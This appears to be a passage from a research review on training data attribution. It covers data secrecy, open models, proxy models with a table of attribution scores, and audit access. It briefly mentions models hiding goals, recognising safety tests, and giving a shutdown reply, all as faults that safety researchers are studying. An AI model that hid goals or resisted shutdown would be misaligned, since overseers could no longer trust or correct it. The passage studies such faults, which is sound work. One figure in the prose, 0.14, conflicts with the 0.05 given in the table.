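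Companies may do much more attribution than they publish. Good data curation gives them a competitive advantage, so a detailed account of what they traced could help a rival. It could also expose private or copyrighted text. The absence of attribution from a system card, the report a company publishes about a new model, is therefore very weak evidence that the company didn't use it. Estimates of total effort based on public work are likely too low, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

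### Outsiders lack the training data

An outside researcher usually cannot trace a leading model's behaviour to its training data, because the company that built the model keeps the data secret. Cheng and colleagues give four reasons for this secrecy. The choice of data is a competitive advantage, some of the data is licensed from others, and some may contain personal information, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. Publishing the data would also make copyright lawsuits more likely.

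Releasing a model's parameters doesn't solve this problem, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the gradient of any text but doesn't know which texts the developer trained it on. A public collection of web pages, like the one Vetter and colleagues searched, is only a substitute for the actual training data.

Transparency laws may not help much either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A researcher could learn from a summary that a model was trained on a particular kind of website, but would need the text itself for gradient-based attribution.

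Cheng and colleagues think it would be easier to persuade the developer of a fine-tuned model to disclose its fine-tuning data than to persuade a leading company to disclose all its pre-training data. The fine-tuning data would be enough to investigate faults that arose during fine-tuning.

### Using fully open models

The most reliable way around the problem is to study a model whose developer has published everything. Ai2's OLMo models have made several of the strongest studies possible. Xiao and Aranguri needed the preference data and the model from before preference training, and Matlin and colleagues needed the pre-training data. EleutherAI's smaller Pythia models made possible Chen and colleagues' work on induction heads.

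A researcher can also combine open data with a model whose original training data is secret. Reddy and colleagues could test their filtered version of the Tulu 3 dataset on Qwen and Llama models without knowing how Alibaba or Meta had trained the base models.

However, open models may not have the faults that matter most. A small model may be unable to hide a goal or recognise a safety test. If so, researchers can't use it to find out which data teaches these abilities. Results about ordinary faults, such as complying with harmful requests, are more likely to be relevant to commercial models. But a commercial model will have gone through different post-training, so a researcher studying an open model would be testing whether the method works rather than finding the cause of the commercial model's behaviour.

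### Small models as substitutes

Outsiders could also train a similar model and compute attribution scores on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this for images, music and text. They used TRAK to compute scores on various substitute models, or proxies, and checked the scores by retraining the target model on 50 random subsets of its data.

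| Target model | Proxy | Size compared with the target | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | The same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| | Simple network without image-specific layers | 4% | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | The same design | 100% | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 52% | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 149% | 0.29 |
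| GPT-2 (text) | The same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| | A tiny GPT-2 trained on simple stories | 3% | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that proxies work well when their architecture is similar to the target's, even if their size differs, and poorly otherwise. The results mostly support this, but similarity is hard to judge from outside. ResNet-18 has a design related to ResNet-9's, yet it was a worse proxy for ResNet-9 than a plain convolutional network, which scored 0.14. The nine-layer music model was also a much worse proxy than the three-layer one. An outsider who knew only the general type of model could easily choose a bad proxy and would have no way to find out.

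The researchers trained some proxies to imitate the target's outputs, which made their predictions more similar but barely improved the attribution scores. For DistilGPT2, the score rose from 0.165 to 0.168. Two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients. This result is discouraging for people who investigate commercial models, because they can often only query them.

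The text results also show that a good proxy achieves little when the underlying method is weak. DistilGPT2 almost matched GPT-2, but GPT-2's own score was only 0.17. In another test, attribution using a version of GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the data scored 0.18, slightly better than the 0.16 for the fine-tuned model. Training on the 60% of the data that this version ranked highest also worked about as well as training on the fine-tuned model's top 60%, and better than training on a random 60%. This helps developers choose data in advance, but for someone investigating a model's misbehavior, it raises the possibility that the scores mostly reflect which examples are useful in general and little that is specific to that model.

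Proxies may be especially unreliable for the behaviour that interests safety researchers. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which models with 125 million parameters helped choose data for a model ten times as large. But a small proxy might have led someone investigating the shutdown reply to passages that only shared words with it, rather than to the Hal scene.

A proxy also can't replace missing data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the full training set, since attribution involves scoring the examples in it. Their approach would suit an author whose work is in a known dataset and who wants to know how much that work affected a secret model. Someone studying a leading chatbot usually has neither the model nor the data.

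### Asking the developer

A company could answer questions about its training data without publishing the data. A researcher would send in a query, and the company would run the attribution and return some of the results. Cheng and colleagues think a company would most likely both limit the results to examples from data it can share, such as Wikipedia, and name the source of each example without showing its text.

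Hiding some results could seriously mislead researchers. If a private dataset caused a fault, the researcher would see only the most influential public examples and might blame them. The company could reduce this risk by reporting how much of the total influence came from the examples it withheld. Source labels are a better substitute for the text when the question is about a group of documents. For example, an investigator only needs the supplier's name to find out whether an outside supplier's data caused a fault. But they would need the text to judge whether a surprising result was a real influence or an error.

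Companies have little reason to offer either service. Doing so would make them more accountable for poor data and help authors find out whether a model was trained on their work. Cheng and colleagues expect most companies to keep attribution for internal use, and think governments are very unlikely to require public access.

Access for auditors is more plausible. A government could require a company to let qualified outside auditors run attribution queries, under rules that protect trade secrets. The auditors could start from a model's worst answers and examine the data behind them instead of reading the whole dataset. They would still depend on the company to include all the data and to use an accurate method. They could test the company's tool by adding some harmful records to a small fine-tuning run and seeing whether the tool finds them.

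### Where outside help is most useful

Outsiders probably add least by making attribution efficient enough to use on the largest models, since companies have the data, the computers and a commercial reason to do it. The same is true of work that mainly raises benchmark scores.

Outsiders can add more by testing whether attribution finds the causes of bad behaviour. They can do this on open models, and the most useful experiments need only fine-tuning. Companies have less reason to publish negative results or to compare their tools with a simple search. The largest gap is in testing predictions across several stages of post-training, since commercial models go through several and most retraining tests cover only one. Auditors will also need ways to check a company's attribution results, and the company has a conflict of interest in designing them.

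Someone who wants attribution to have more priority would argue that the work is cheap and that few people are doing it. They could point out that a field with perhaps 45 safety researchers produced several new methods and at least seven studies of misbehaviour in 2026, even though the largest funding call of 2025 had no separate category for it. On this view, commercial interest strengthens the case for outside funding, because companies will concentrate on improving their products and leave difficult safety investigations to others.

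Someone could accept all of those figures and still put other safety work first. Pragmatic interpretability has about as many people working on it, and its methods have already explained faults in commercial models. This person might also take the lack of dedicated funding as a sign that attribution has not yet been shown to work better than simpler methods. They would fund a few careful comparisons and wait for the results before encouraging more people to join the field.

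Someone who wants to combine attribution with mechanistic interpretability would object to counting them as separate fields. Arb Research's list of work on sparse coding includes papers by Gonçalo Paulo and Lucia Quirke, who have since led projects on attribution. If interpretability researchers can switch this easily, the quickest way to get more attribution research may be to persuade people who already study model internals to change the training data and retrain.
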